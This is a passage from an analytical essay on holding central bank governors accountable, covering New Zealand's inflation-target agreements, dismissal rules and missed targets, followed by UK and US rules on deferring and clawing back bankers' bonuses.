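The ground for dismissal that concerns targets refers to the governor's performance and doesn't mention a specific inflation rate. A governor can therefore miss the target and keep the job if the minister thinks the decisions were sound. The wording would also allow a minister to remove a governor who made poor decisions but hit the target by luck, though this seems unlikely to happen. In terms of the linear contract, the penalty depends on the minister's judgement of the governor as well as on the inflation figure.

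The minister could also have the governor removed if they failed to agree on new targets. If the government set price stability aside, the existing targets lapsed and the two had 30 days to agree on replacements. A governor could therefore lose the job for refusing to aim for higher inflation. The Act protected the governor from secret pressure, but an elected government could still get its way if it acted openly.

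The published target also covered only part of the job. Almost half of the Act's clauses deal with bank supervision, and the governor held those powers too. The governor could also be removed for supervising banks inadequately, but no signed agreement defined adequate supervision. Reddell reports that the people who worked on the law paid little or no attention to how well a single decision-maker would suit the Bank's regulatory work.

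### The two agreements of 1990

Brash was already in office when the Act took effect, so it gave him and the minister 30 days to set his targets. They signed an agreement on 2 March 1990, which the New Zealand Gazette published in *Education and Finance Notices* (1990). A second agreement replaced it nine months later, after an election had brought the National Party to power. The Gazette published that agreement in *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement* (1991).

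| | March 1990 | December 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Minister of finance | David Caygill (Labour) | Ruth Richardson (National) |
| Target for annual inflation | 0 to 2 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Deadline | Year ending December 1992 | Year ending December 1993 |
| Measure | Consumer price index | Consumer price index |
| After a listed shock | The minister and governor can set a new target | The target stands, and the Bank has to explain the miss |

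The December agreement allows inflation to leave the range because of a large change in import or export prices, a change in sales tax or other indirect taxes, a natural disaster or livestock epidemic, or a change in government or local authority charges. It also allows for a gap between the consumer price index and an alternative index that treats housing costs differently.

The last of these exceptions is about measurement. New Zealand's index was unusual because it included house purchases and mortgage interest. When the Bank raised interest rates to bring inflation down, mortgage payments rose and pushed measured inflation up. The Bank therefore had to publish an adjusted index, and the March agreement required that outsiders be able to verify the calculation.

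In both agreements, the allowance covers only the direct effect of a shock. If a higher sales tax adds 2 percent to prices, the Bank can let prices rise by that amount once, but it has to resist the further inflation that would follow if workers demanded higher wages to compensate. The March agreement rules out wage rises and wider profit margins as grounds for a new target. This is sensible, because expected inflation becomes actual inflation through higher wages and margins, and the scheme was meant to change expectations.

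The Bank itself estimated how much each shock had added to prices, so the governor was partly responsible for the adjusted figure by which the board and the minister would judge him. A linear contract avoids this problem because it uses only the published inflation rate.

The new deadline came from the National Party, which had campaigned for the same target but a slower approach to it. Brash agreed, partly because the Gulf crisis threatened to push up oil prices. Under the first agreement, he would have been tested against the target while still in office, but the new deadline fell four months after his term was due to end on 31 August 1993. This made no difference, because inflation reached the range in 1991.

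### The salary link

The governor's pay never fell automatically when inflation rose, though many people came to believe it did. A French school once wrote to Brash about a national exam in which this was apparently the right answer. Under the Act, the minister and the governor agree the governor's pay after consulting the board, and Brash's contract called for pay comparable to the private sector's. The board did take missed targets into account when it advised on his pay.

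Somebody did propose a direct link. Brash told Levy that "we thought of adopting that approach" when the law was taking shape, and that it had theoretical attractions, but he didn't say whose idea it was. The evidence is weak because it is one participant's recollection about ten years later, though Brash was governor while the bill went through and was well placed to know.

His explanation for dropping the bonus is plausible. Bringing inflation down raises unemployment for a while, so Brash might have collected a six-figure sum just as unemployment peaked, which everyone involved thought would look terrible.

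The same thing happens in the Barro-Gordon model with the numbers used earlier. Suppose people still expect 5 percent inflation when the contract begins. The governor picks 1.67 percent, output falls 3.33 percent below normal, and the governor's reward is 6.67 units higher than it would have been at 5 percent inflation. The contract is working as intended, but the governor gains most in the year that is worst for the public. Once people expect low inflation, the problem largely disappears. The objection therefore applies mainly to introducing a contract while inflation is high, which is also when a government is most likely to want one.

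The closest thing to a financial penalty for inflation was the Bank's fixed budget. In 1990 Richardson and Brash set it at 56.7 million New Zealand dollars a year for five years, with no allowance for inflation. At 5 percent inflation, the Bank would have lost about a fifth of its purchasing power by the end. When Brash complained, Richardson told him that since he believed in price stability, he should prove it. But the Bank cut its costs so quickly that by the fifth year it was spending about 38 percent less than the limit, so the penalty can't have put much pressure on it.

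### Dismissal as a penalty

Dismissal is also a penalty. In *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, Walsh (1995) interprets the Act as a dismissal rule, which he thought could mimic his contract.

The threat of dismissal can replace a penalty that rises steadily with inflation, even though a governor either keeps the job or loses it. Because monetary policy is uncertain, the risk of being fired rises with the inflation the governor aims for. Suppose inflation can land anywhere up to one point above or below the governor's aim, with every result equally likely. The government fires the governor if inflation exceeds 1 percent, and the governor values the job at 4, in the same units as before. A governor who aims at zero never crosses the limit, one who aims at 0.5 percent crosses it a quarter of the time, and one who aims at 1 percent crosses it half the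 time. Each extra point of inflation therefore adds 50 percentage points to the risk of losing something worth 4, an expected loss of 2. That equals the penalty in the linear contract, so the governor aims at zero and, in a normal year, keeps the job.

The limit has to move when a supply shock hits. In the drought that cuts output by 3 percent, society wants 1 percent inflation. If the limit stays at 1 percent, a governor who aims for that rate will be dismissed half the time. In an equally large boom, society wants inflation of −1 percent, but the governor can aim at zero without risking dismissal, and does. Raising the limit to 2 percent in the drought and lowering it to zero in the boom solves both problems. The limit also has to allow for errors in the index. If mortgage costs push measured inflation half a point above the true figure, the limit should rise by half a point.

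Walsh found that the best rule dismisses the governor when inflation passes a critical level, which depends on supply shocks and measurement error, and he concluded that the Act had essentially this structure. The exceptions listed in the policy targets agreement adjust the limit for shocks, and the clause about housing costs adjusts it for measurement error. The match is not exact, because the Act never says that a governor must be dismissed once inflation passes the adjusted limit. Walsh's rule also sets only a ceiling on inflation, while the agreements had a floor at zero, so on paper a governor could be dismissed for letting prices fall.

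Dismissal is also harder to calibrate than a fine. A governor with a good offer from a commercial bank might value the job at 2 instead of 4. The expected loss from each point of inflation is then only 1, and once people work this out, inflation settles at 1 percent and the governor has an even chance of dismissal every year. The government also cannot increase the penalty much, because the most it can take away is the job. A governor who is sure to be fired at 3 percent inflation has nothing more to lose at 10 percent. This is limited liability again, and it applies sooner here than with a fine that grows with inflation.

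### Would a government really fire its governor?

Reddell asks in a footnote why a minister who is prone to accept too much inflation would ever dismiss a governor for delivering it. McCallum makes the same objection to contracts.

Walsh argues that the threat to dismiss a governor is credible if the government has good replacements. If only one person in the country could run the central bank, the government would keep that person whatever happened to inflation. Dismissing the governor doesn't reverse the extra output that the surprise inflation has already produced. In advance, the government is better off with a rule that it will apply, because it too wants people to expect low inflation. New Zealand had fewer than four million people, so the supply of replacements may have been a constraint. Sherwin mentions the limited pool of expertise as a concern about appointing outsiders to a policy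 committee.

The government can also get around the rule less conspicuously, by raising the limit. Once wage contracts are signed, the minister would welcome some extra inflation, and so would a governor who shares society's aims, as long as they kept their job, so both can gain by agreeing on a higher target. Walsh found that this scope for renegotiation gives the government an incentive to set the limit too high, so the rule reduces the inflation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

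Brash thought publicity would deter a government from loosening the target for electoral gain. Higher inflation helps a government only if it is unexpected, and he couldn't see what a government would gain by announcing in an election year that the target was now 5 to 8 percent, since interest rates would jump at once. This is a good argument against large changes but a weaker one against small changes, especially when workers' wages are fixed for the rest of the year. The change of December 1990 gives some support to both sides. The minister and governor publicly loosened the agreement within ten months, largely because of an election promise, but they moved only the date and kept the target range the same.

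Walsh's answer about replacements shows that firing a governor does the government little harm, but not that the government has a reason to do it. Walsh (2002) returned to this problem in *When should central bankers be fired?* and found that, for reasonable values of the model's parameters, the government's promise to follow a dismissal rule is believable in a trigger-strategy equilibrium, where people trust the promise until the first time the government spares a governor it should have dismissed.

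In the earlier example, if the government lets the governor get away with surprise inflation, society's loss that year falls from 4 to 2.67, a gain of 1.33. If people then expect 2 percent inflation for good, the loss in every later year is 6 instead of 4. The government does better by keeping its promise as long as it weights each year's losses at more than 40 percent of the previous year's. Most governments probably give later losses that much weight in normal times, but one that expects to lose an election in three months may not.

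The 2002 paper also finds that, when shocks hit inflation, the best dismissal rule resembles a modified nominal income rule, which combines inflation and output. Inflation alone is a poor guide to misconduct. In our example, a good governor delivers 1 percent inflation in the drought, while one who exploits people's trust in a normal year delivers 1.33 percent. But output is 2 percent below normal in the first case and 1.33 percent above normal in the second. Adding half of this output gap to inflation gives zero for the good governor and 2 for the other. Such a rule needs no list of exceptions and no estimate of the drought from the Bank, but it does need a reliable figure for the output gap, which is much harder to measure than consumer prices. *Transparent rules for deposing central bankers* (Arayssi, 2015) compares rules that use nominal output with rules that use inflation, and finds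 that a dismissal rule makes policy more credible than giving the banker full discretion.

The best defence of the dismissal rule is that people can check a promise to fire the governor more easily than a promise of low inflation. Without that difference, the rule would arguably be unnecessary, because a government that cares enough about its reputation to keep the first promise should, by the same arithmetic, keep the second. When inflation rises, people can't tell whether the government gave in to temptation or responded sensibly to a shock, but they can see whether the governor still has a job. New Zealand's Act had only part of this advantage, because a minister who kept a governor after a miss could always say that the governor's performance had been adequate.

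## What happened when New Zealand's governors missed the target

Don Brash kept inflation inside the 0 to 2 percent target range from 1991 until mid-1995, though always in the upper half. Then a boom pushed it above 2 percent, and for the first time a finance minister had to decide what to do about a governor who had missed the target.

### The breaches of 1995 and 1996

The fullest account is *Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), from a study of inflation targeting that Frederic Mishkin and Adam Posen wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In December 1993 the Reserve Bank saw signs that the recovery might be stronger than expected, but thought raising interest rates would be premature. After a decade of reforms, nobody knew how fast the economy could grow without setting off inflation. By mid-1994 the economy was growing at 6 percent a year, and the Bank tightened policy sharply. It still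 forecast inflation of about 1.8 percent throughout 1995, just under the limit, while several private forecasters expected a breach. When reporters asked the finance minister, Bill Birch, whether he would dismiss Brash if that happened, he replied that the Bank's forecasts gave no reason to expect one.

In May 1995 the Bank conceded that it would miss the target. Underlying inflation, the adjusted figure that counted for the target, peaked at 2.2 percent in the second quarter and was back at 2 percent in the year to September. The unadjusted consumer price index rose by 4.6 percent, largely because of mortgage payments. Mishkin and Posen worry about the Bank helping to define its own measure of success, but the statistics office supplied the mortgage adjustment, usually the main source of the gap between the two figures.

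Brash took "full responsibility" for not acting sooner. He also said the breach was temporary and that he wouldn't resign, and Birch backed him.

The second breach came within a year. Underlying inflation passed 2 percent again in the first quarter of 1996, and in June the Bank forecast a peak of 2.6 percent. The board had already written to Birch on 19 April, supporting Brash's performance and recommending that he stay. It based its argument mostly on the trend in underlying inflation. The figure for the third quarter was 2.3 percent, below the forecast peak but still outside the range.

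### Why Brash kept his job

In *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand*, a speech he gave shortly before the October 1996 election, Brash asked, "So how come I still have my job?" He answered that the board's non-executive directors had formally reviewed his performance twice in a year and found in his favour both times. The Bank's own projections had prompted both reviews.

The directors looked at why inflation was going to exceed the range, and at the decisions Brash had made a year or so earlier, when tighter policy could still have prevented it. They examined his reasons for those decisions, the quality of the Bank's forecasting, and whether inflation was likely to come back down promptly. An outcome measure had prompted the review, but the directors judged Brash mainly on process measures. The agreement's wording allowed this, because it required him to run policy "with the intention" of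 keeping inflation in the range. A miss wasn't in itself grounds for dismissal.

Brash thought it helped that policy had been tight since 1994 and that the Bank had been more pessimistic about inflation than most other forecasters. The second point is less convincing for 1995, when some private forecasters predicted the breach but the Bank did not.

*Inflation targeting three decades on* (Brash, 2017) gives a stricter account of the original understanding, in which a governor could be dismissed for missing the target unless there was a clearly identifiable outside shock. The 1995 breach came instead from a domestic boom, especially in construction. A dismissal rule like the one Walsh described, applied mechanically, would have removed Brash from office for missing the target by 0.2 percentage points.

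That would have been a poor decision, because the Bank couldn't control inflation that precisely. In August 1991 it had forecast inflation of 2 percent for the year to December, and the result was 1 percent. If the Bank could be wrong by a full point over four months, a miss of 0.2 points is very weak evidence of how well the governor did. Even if the typical error were only half a point and errors followed a bell curve, a governor whose forecast was 1.8 percent would have had about a one in three chance of exceeding 2 percent. Brash said in October 1995 that a forecast of 1.8 or 1.9 percent left no room for error and that he would rather aim for the middle of the range.

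He insisted that the reviews mattered. Both the directors and the minister had said publicly that their support depended on inflation returning to the range reasonably soon. He also believed that the Bank had taken hard decisions earlier because of the threat. He was not a neutral witness, but public reviews of this kind plausibly worried him. He didn't lose his job over them or, as far as the published accounts show, any money. Mishkin and Posen conclude that, judged as an optimal contract, the arrangement did not penalise the governor for exceeding the target written in it.

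### What the narrow range cost

Trying to stay in the range also hurt the rest of the economy. The interest rate on 90-day bank bills, which the Bank influenced but didn't set, rose from about 4.5 percent in January 1994 to over 9 percent that December. It then stayed between 8.2 and 10.3 percent until Brash's 1996 speech. Over the same period, the New Zealand dollar rose 15 percent against the currencies of the country's trading partners.

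Mishkin and Posen blame these swings partly on the one-year horizon. Monetary policy affects inflation through several channels at different speeds. A stronger currency makes imports cheaper fairly quickly, while higher interest rates restrain spending and prices over a year or two. A governor who must hit a narrow target every year therefore has to rely on the exchange rate, or move interest rates much further than would be necessary with more time. Economists call this risk instrument instability, meaning that policymakers must move their tools by ever larger amounts to keep the target variable steady.

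The exchange rate was also the wrong tool for this boom. Construction costs in Auckland rose by 11.8 percent in the year to March 1995, and a strong currency does little to hold down the price of building a house. It does hurt exporters, who therefore bore much of the cost of fighting inflation that had started elsewhere in the economy.

The bottom of the range also caused problems. In late 1991, when inflation was falling faster than planned, the Bank eased sharply to avoid falling below it. By October the currency had dropped to its lowest level in five years.

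It is hard to say how much of this the contract caused. New Zealand is a small economy whose boom was out of step with the rest of the world, so interest rates and the currency would probably have moved a lot without it. Brash argued that the exchange rate had become steadier from month to month, which is compatible with large swings over two years. Unemployment had fallen from 11 to 6 percent in less than four years, and for the first time in decades a strong upswing had not ended in an inflation or balance-of-payments crisis. The damage was also political. By early 1996 public debate had shifted from inflation to high interest rates, and some people were calling for the Bank to be abolished.

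### Moving the limit

New Zealand held its first election under proportional representation in October 1996, and the populist party New Zealand First held the balance of power. It had campaigned to add growth and unemployment to the Bank's goals, while Labour wanted an inflation target of −1 to 3 percent. Birch said publicly that the target was part of the coalition talks. On 10 December, the day National and New Zealand First agreed to govern together, Birch and Brash signed a new policy targets agreement that set the target at 0 to 3 percent.

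Brash had feared that a wider range would raise people's expectations of inflation and make the Bank slower to react. After the range was widened, he called the change modest, since the Bank would now aim for 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

There was a good technical case for widening the range. If errors have a standard deviation of one point, a governor who aims for the middle will miss a two-point range about 32 percent of the time and a three-point range about 13 percent of the time. But the change also ended the breach, because the latest figure for underlying inflation, 2.3 percent, was above the old limit and below the new one. Brash's reprieve had depended on inflation returning to the range, but the range was widened before that happened. Coalition politics is enough to explain the change, even if nobody wanted to protect Brash. Still, the change fits Walsh's earlier warning that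 a government able to renegotiate would tend to set the limit too high.

### From a personal contract to a committee

Later governments loosened the contract further, usually for sensible reasons. Michael Cullen, who had criticised the Bank sharply in opposition, became Labour's finance minister in December 1999 and signed a new agreement with Brash that month. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Policy Targets Agreement* allows for inflation to fall outside the range "on occasions". The Bank must then explain why and say how it will bring inflation back. It must also avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate, a requirement that was a direct response to the troubles of the mid-1990s.

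Cullen then asked Lars Svensson to review monetary policy. According to *New Zealand Reserve Bank Reform Phase One* (Thirkell-White, 2019), Svensson found that the Bank was already practising "flexible" inflation targeting. It tried to hit the target over the medium term and tolerated a temporary miss when correcting it quickly would harm output too much. He also recommended replacing the single decision-maker with a committee, but the Bank was reluctant and the government didn't insist.

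When Brash left for politics in 2002, his successor, Alan Bollard, agreed to a target of 1 to 3 percent on average over the medium term. This was better economic policy than a yearly test because it left more room to respond to shocks, but it was much harder to enforce. Under the agreement of March 1990, anyone could have looked up inflation for the year to December 1992 and seen whether Brash had succeeded. With a medium-term average, inflation of 4 percent this year may still be consistent with the target, and there is no set date for judging whether the governor has failed.

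The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*, most of which took effect in April 2019, added a second goal of supporting maximum sustainable employment. It also gave monetary policy to a committee of five to seven people, chaired by the governor. A majority of members come from inside the Bank, and two or three come from outside.

A document called a remit replaced the policy targets agreement. The minister and the governor had to try to agree on the first remit, but the minister has issued each later one alone, after considering the Bank's advice. This removed one of the checks that Brash had listed in 1996, the need to find a governor willing to commit to the target. Governors can now complain that the target was unreasonable, which they could hardly do after signing an agreement.

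The case for a committee is that several people usually make better decisions under uncertainty than one, because they pool what they know and debate restrains extreme views. Thirkell-White adds that a committee shows the public that somebody has weighed competing interests. He also warns against exaggerating the change, since Graeme Wheeler, who became governor after Bollard, already discussed decisions with three senior colleagues. But the change to accountability was large, because no one person was now solely responsible for the decisions.

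The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* completed the overhaul. A new board governs everything at the Bank except monetary policy, with the governor as chief executive. Like the old board, it reviews the governor's performance, and the governor can't take part in that discussion. An independent pay authority sets the governor's salary, so the minister and governor can no longer negotiate a bonus for low inflation. In December 2023, a new government removed the employment goal but left the rest in place.

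### Who can lose the job today

The governor-general can remove the governor or another committee member on the finance minister's advice, after the minister has consulted the attorney-general. The table leaves out grounds such as misconduct and outside jobs, which have little to do with inflation.

| Office-holder | Grounds that might apply after a missed target |
|---|---|
| Governor | Neglect of duty, inadequate performance as committee chair, or any ground that applies to other committee members |
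| Other committee members | The committee breached its duties and the member agreed to a decision that contributed, or the member failed to use reasonable care, diligence and skill |

The 1989 Act's ground for dismissal over the policy targets has no counterpart here. One ground is inadequate performance as chair, but the chair's listed duties are to preside at meetings and to do whatever else the Act and the committee's charter require. A governor could perform those duties well even if the committee made bad decisions. A minister who wanted to dismiss somebody over inflation would probably have to argue that the committee had failed to make policy as the law requires, or that a member had been careless. Both arguments are about conduct, and a high inflation figure isn't enough to prove either.

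The law tries to keep some individual responsibility by presuming that a member who attended a meeting agreed with its decision unless that member openly dissented. But the charter tells members to seek consensus, so they seldom dissent openly, and the whole committee shares the blame. Even when the Bank's own staff are removed from the committee, they keep their jobs.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2024

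The miss was much larger under Adrian Orr, who became governor in March 2018. According to Statistics New Zealand, inflation passed 3 percent in the second quarter of 2021 and peaked at 7.3 percent a year later. It did not return to the 1 to 3 percent range until the third quarter of 2024, after thirteen quarters above it.

| Episode | Top of the range | Peak inflation | What happened to the governor |
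|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2 | 2.2 (underlying) | Stayed, with the minister's support |
| 1996 | 2 | 2.3 (underlying, third quarter) | Stayed after a formal review, and the range widened |
| 2021–2024 | 3 | 7.3 (unadjusted) | Reappointed while inflation was above 7 percent |

The two measures aren't quite comparable, but no plausible adjustment would make the last miss look like the others.

Orr's first term was due to end in March 2023, so the government had to decide whether to reappoint him when inflation was near its peak. In November 2022, with inflation at 7.2 percent, the Labour finance minister, Grant Robertson, reappointed him for another five years. The 2021 Act required Robertson to consult other parties but gave them no veto. National objected and wanted only a short extension, until after the next election.

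Orr resigned on 5 March 2025, about two years into the new term. In his statement he noted that inflation was back at target and the economy was recovering. The chair of the board, Neil Quigley, called it a personal decision. In June the Bank explained that Orr had been in dispute with the government over the Bank's budget, and that the board was prepared to accept considerably less money than he thought the Bank needed. In *Thinking about the MPC*, a 2025 post on his blog Croaking Cassandra, Reddell, a persistent critic of Orr, describes an "engineered exit" after Orr lost his temper in meetings with Treasury officials and then with the minister. Quigley resigned in August, under criticism for how the board had handled Orr's departure.

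Christian Hawkesby, Orr's deputy, filled in as governor. Anna Breman, previously a deputy head of Sweden's central bank, took over on 1 December 2025.

### Did anyone pay for the miss?

Inflation is not the reason for Orr's departure in any of these accounts. He left over a budget dispute, when inflation was near the middle of the target range. The earlier high inflation may have lost him goodwill that he needed in that dispute, particularly with a National government that had opposed his reappointment. But a penalty that comes three years late, in a dispute about something else, gives the next governor little reason to be more careful about inflation.

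The other members of the committee fared no worse. Reddell cites Bob Buckle, an outside member since the committee began. Buckle shared responsibility for the inflation and for bond purchases that lost taxpayers about 11 billion New Zealand dollars. One finance minister reappointed him, and the next, from the other main party, extended his term.

Reddell thinks the most plausible penalty for a central banker is not being reappointed. Dismissing a governor mid-term means making a public accusation and defending it, whereas a minister can decline to renew a term without much awkwardness. Reddell therefore disagrees with experts who recommend a single term for everyone on a monetary policy committee. One of them is David Archer, a former chief economist of the Reserve Bank. Archer told Reddell that he favours a power to remove people for policy failure, provided that the objective is clear and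 the procedure for judging a person's contribution is robust and protected from political interference. He finds the second condition harder to meet, and he notes that such powers are "almost vanishingly rare internationally".

New Zealand's experience supports Reddell's reasoning about dismissal but is discouraging about reappointment. Orr was reappointed even though his term came up for renewal at almost the worst possible time for him. Reddell blames the old board, which recommended him to its successor. The old board had no staff of its own and little expertise in economics, and a former senior manager of the Bank had often chaired it. In Reddell's view, its members had become more interested in protecting the governor than in challenging him. A more independent panel might have advised differently, though the minister could have ignored its advice.

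Since 2019, the law has also limited governors to two full terms, so the threat of non-renewal disappears once the second begins. Orr's second term began in March 2023, when inflation was still more than twice the top of the target range, and he could not serve a third.

The main defence of Orr and his colleagues is that the shock was global. The pandemic disrupted supply chains, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy and food prices. Inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in the United States, 10.6 percent in the euro area and 11.1 percent in the United Kingdom; New Zealand's peak was lower than all three. The 1990 agreements would have excused at least part of the miss, since they allowed for large changes in import prices.

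Reddell accepts that central banks elsewhere made similar mistakes. He argues against politicians who blamed New Zealand's employment goal by pointing out that banks with quite different goals made those mistakes too. But he holds each bank responsible for its own country's inflation. The Reserve Bank itself decided to keep interest rates very low through 2020, and it was slow to raise them in 2021 and early 2022. He also reports that the Bank's forecasts in 2020 and 2021 suggested it was doing too little to keep inflation up. A board reviewing Orr's conduct as the directors had reviewed Brash's could have treated those forecasts as an excuse or as the main failure.

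Comparing a governor with peers is a reasonable way to separate bad luck from bad judgement, and on that test Orr looks roughly average. But central bankers read the same research and use similar models. If they all make the same mistake, none of them looks bad by comparison. Reddell seems right that part of the miss was avoidable, but a minister would have struggled to prove that one person was at fault. He concedes that assessing a governor can't be mechanical, because outcomes always reflect both decisions and shocks that nobody could foresee.

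### Why governors lose their jobs elsewhere

Governors in other countries do lose their jobs more often when inflation is high. Jakob de Haan of the University of Groningen, Axel Dreher and Jan-Egbert Sturm found this in *When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (2010), using data they assembled on the terms of central bank governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. Political instability, a change of regime, an election and the approaching end of the governor's term also made a change of governor more likely.

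This is weak evidence that governments punish governors for missing targets. For most of the period, few countries had an inflation target. A government might replace a governor who let prices rise, but it might also replace one who refused to print money, and inflation could be high in both cases. Economists often treat frequent turnover as a sign that a central bank lacks independence, which fits the second explanation better. The effect of elections and instability also suggests that many governors left because the people in power had changed.

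The United States is a current example of that danger. In August 2025, while pressing the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates, President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a member of its board, over alleged irregularities in mortgage records from before she took office. Cook denies wrongdoing. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay while she fought the dismissal, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government's reading of the law would turn for-cause removal into "little more than at-will employment". Under the ruling, the president must give notice of the allegations and a chance to respond, and courts can review the result. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were sufficient cause. In October Trump set up a committee to hold a hearing, according to PBS News's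 *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). In November both sides asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook has refused to attend the hearing, now due in December, and her lawyers call its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News's *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

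## Bankers' deferred pay and clawback: contracts for losses that are rare and late

New Zealand's governors also supervised the country's banks, but the agreements they signed set a target only for inflation. Dozens of central banks have a numerical inflation target, but none appears to have a comparable contract for financial stability, which means keeping banks and markets from collapsing.

In *Central Bank Independence*, Carolyn Wilkins (2026) compares monetary policy with financial stability. She sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee but was speaking for herself. She says monetary policy has a clear goal and frequent inflation figures to judge it by, while financial stability has several goals, including safety, resilience and crisis prevention, all of which are matters of probability. Drawing on Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, she adds that success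 in financial stability is often counterfactual, because it consists of a crisis that would have happened but didn't.

A government could still write a contract that penalised an official for a crisis. But if good supervision cuts the chance of a crisis in any year from 5 percent to 3 percent, a five-year term would pass without one 86 percent of the time with good supervision and 77 percent of the time with bad. The penalty would therefore depend mostly on luck. The inflation contract also worked only if the governor cared about whatever the measure left out. A crisis penalty would leave out the loans that an overcautious supervisor stops banks from making, which nobody can count.

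Wilkins warns that losses can surface years after the weakness that caused them, which tempts supervisors to go easy on a troubled bank and hope it recovers. By the time the bank fails, someone else may be in charge of supervision. Persson and Tabellini wanted to make central banks directly answerable for financial stability, but there is no obvious numerical target to hold them to.

Regulators have, however, tied private bankers' pay to the same kind of risk. This is easier because bankers already receive large bonuses that a bank can hold back, and because a bank that loses money on a loan can usually find out who approved it.

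### How the UK holds back bonuses

Before 2008, many banks paid bonuses out of a year's profits even though the loans behind those profits could go bad later. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/24* (2024) lists this kind of pay among the causes of the financial crisis. The Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and its pay rules apply to "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could seriously damage their bank. The rules combine three tools:

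- Deferral means paying part of a bonus years after the banker earned it.
- Malus means reducing or cancelling the part that the bank has not yet paid.
- Clawback means making the banker return a bonus already received.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) considerably shortened bonus deferral for senior managers, the people who answer to the regulator for a named part of the bank. The table shows the minimum deferral for a senior manager with a £1 million bonus.

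| | Old rules, higher-paid senior managers | Rules since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of deferral | 7 years | 4 years |
| First deferred payment | Year 3 | Year 1 |
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Still unpaid after two years | £600,000 | £234,000 |

The amount is lower because banks used to defer 60 percent of a large bonus and now defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest. At least half of the total bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, which lose value automatically if the bank does badly. The bank can claw back a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it, and can extend this period to ten years for senior managers.

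A bank can cut or reclaim pay for misbehaviour, a serious mistake, a sharp fall in performance or a serious failure of risk management. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider a cut even if the failure cost nothing. A trader who breaks the bank's risk limits may lose pay even if the bank hedges the position in time. The rules therefore use process measures as well as outcome measures, so a bank can act before a disaster.

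Banks can also penalise people who did nothing wrong themselves. They have to consider penalising staff who should have known about a problem, were responsible for it because of their seniority, or ran the control functions that should have caught it. A bank's chief risk officer, probably the closest counterpart in banking to a head of AI safety, belongs in the last group. The regulator suggests that people in control functions should usually receive a smaller share of their pay as bonus than the people they check. This protects their judgement, since a large bonus might make them reluctant to stop profitable business, but it also leaves the bank less to take back.

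Staff must promise not to insure themselves against these cuts, for example by paying someone to make up a lost bonus. Without this rule, a banker could take careless risks and have someone else cover the lost pay.

Malus is much easier to use than clawback because the bank still holds the money. It can withhold the award, and it should freeze the award while it investigates. Clawback requires the bank to recover money from someone who may have left, spent it or hired a lawyer. The length of deferral therefore matters even though clawback lasts longer, because malus can only be used before the award is paid out.

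Getting banks to penalise senior managers is harder. The Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed events that had led banks to cut an employee's unpaid bonus and found that in 80 percent of them no senior manager lost anything. Some of these events may have been frauds that no manager could have spotted, but the regulator took the figure as a sign that banks weren't following its guidance. Since October 2025, banks have had to consider cuts further up the management chain. The regulator declined to say how serious an event has to be before managers lose pay, so boards still have to decide whether to penalise their own colleagues, and McCallum's objection to the inflation contract applies here too.

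### Why the UK shortened the wait

The first UK rules required three years of deferral. A parliamentary commission then recommended that regulators should be able to defer a substantial part of bankers' pay for up to ten years, because problems in banking can take that long to appear. Between 2011 and 2017, for example, banks paid fines and compensation for mis-selling payment protection insurance, a practice that had begun at least a decade earlier. In 2015 the regulators chose seven years for senior managers, about the length of a business cycle, which they put at five to seven years. Credit cycles, in which lending booms and collapses, last longer, from eight to thirty years.

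By 2024 the debate had shifted to competitiveness, with banks complaining that long deferral made it hard to hire from abroad or from technology companies. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said that pay rules had made the UK an "international outlier", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The regulators proposed deferral periods of five years for senior managers and four for everyone else, but settled on four for everyone after hearing from the industry.

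The regulators' main evidence is an internal analysis of how long it takes to discover that a decision went wrong. About 70 percent of bad outcomes came to light within four years, and less than half within three. The figures come from large banks' reports for 2018 to 2022, and the Prudential Regulation Authority calls them indicative rather than definitive. The panel that reviewed its cost-benefit analysis pointed out that a draft hadn't discussed the other 30 percent. The regulators replied that clawback and freezing awards during investigations would deal with those cases.

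That reply is only partly convincing. The 70 percent is a share of events, not of losses, so one ruinous loan book counts the same as a minor breach. Banks can report only what they have found, so the data undercount the problems that take longest to surface. The UK also had no banking crisis between 2018 and 2022, so the analysis is weak evidence about the kind of losses that prompted these rules. Four years may well be long enough for ordinary misconduct to surface, but it is clearly too short to cover a credit cycle.

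### The American approach and the failures of 2023

US law does much less to defer bankers' pay. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to write rules on incentive pay at financial companies. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and several agencies did so again in 2024, but none became final. Many large American banks defer pay under their own policies.

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a clawback rule for listed companies. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any bonus that its executives received over the previous three years because of the wrong figures, whether or not they were at fault. The rule is close to a formula, so a board has little room to be lenient, but it covers only bad accounting. The British rules cover almost any serious failure but leave the decision to the bank.

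Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 exposed this gap. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and its depositors withdrew their money. Companies did not yet have to comply with the clawback rule, and it wouldn't have helped anyway, because the bank had taken a bad risk without misstating its accounts. Dodd-Frank also lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation take back two years' pay from executives who were substantially responsible for a failure, but only when the government winds up a company under a special procedure, which it didn't use for Silicon Valley Bank. So the Corporation sued 17 of the bank's former officers and directors in January 2025, nearly two years after the collapse. Such a lawsuit can lead to large damages, but the Corporation has to prove fault in court.

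### What a contract for rare disasters would look like

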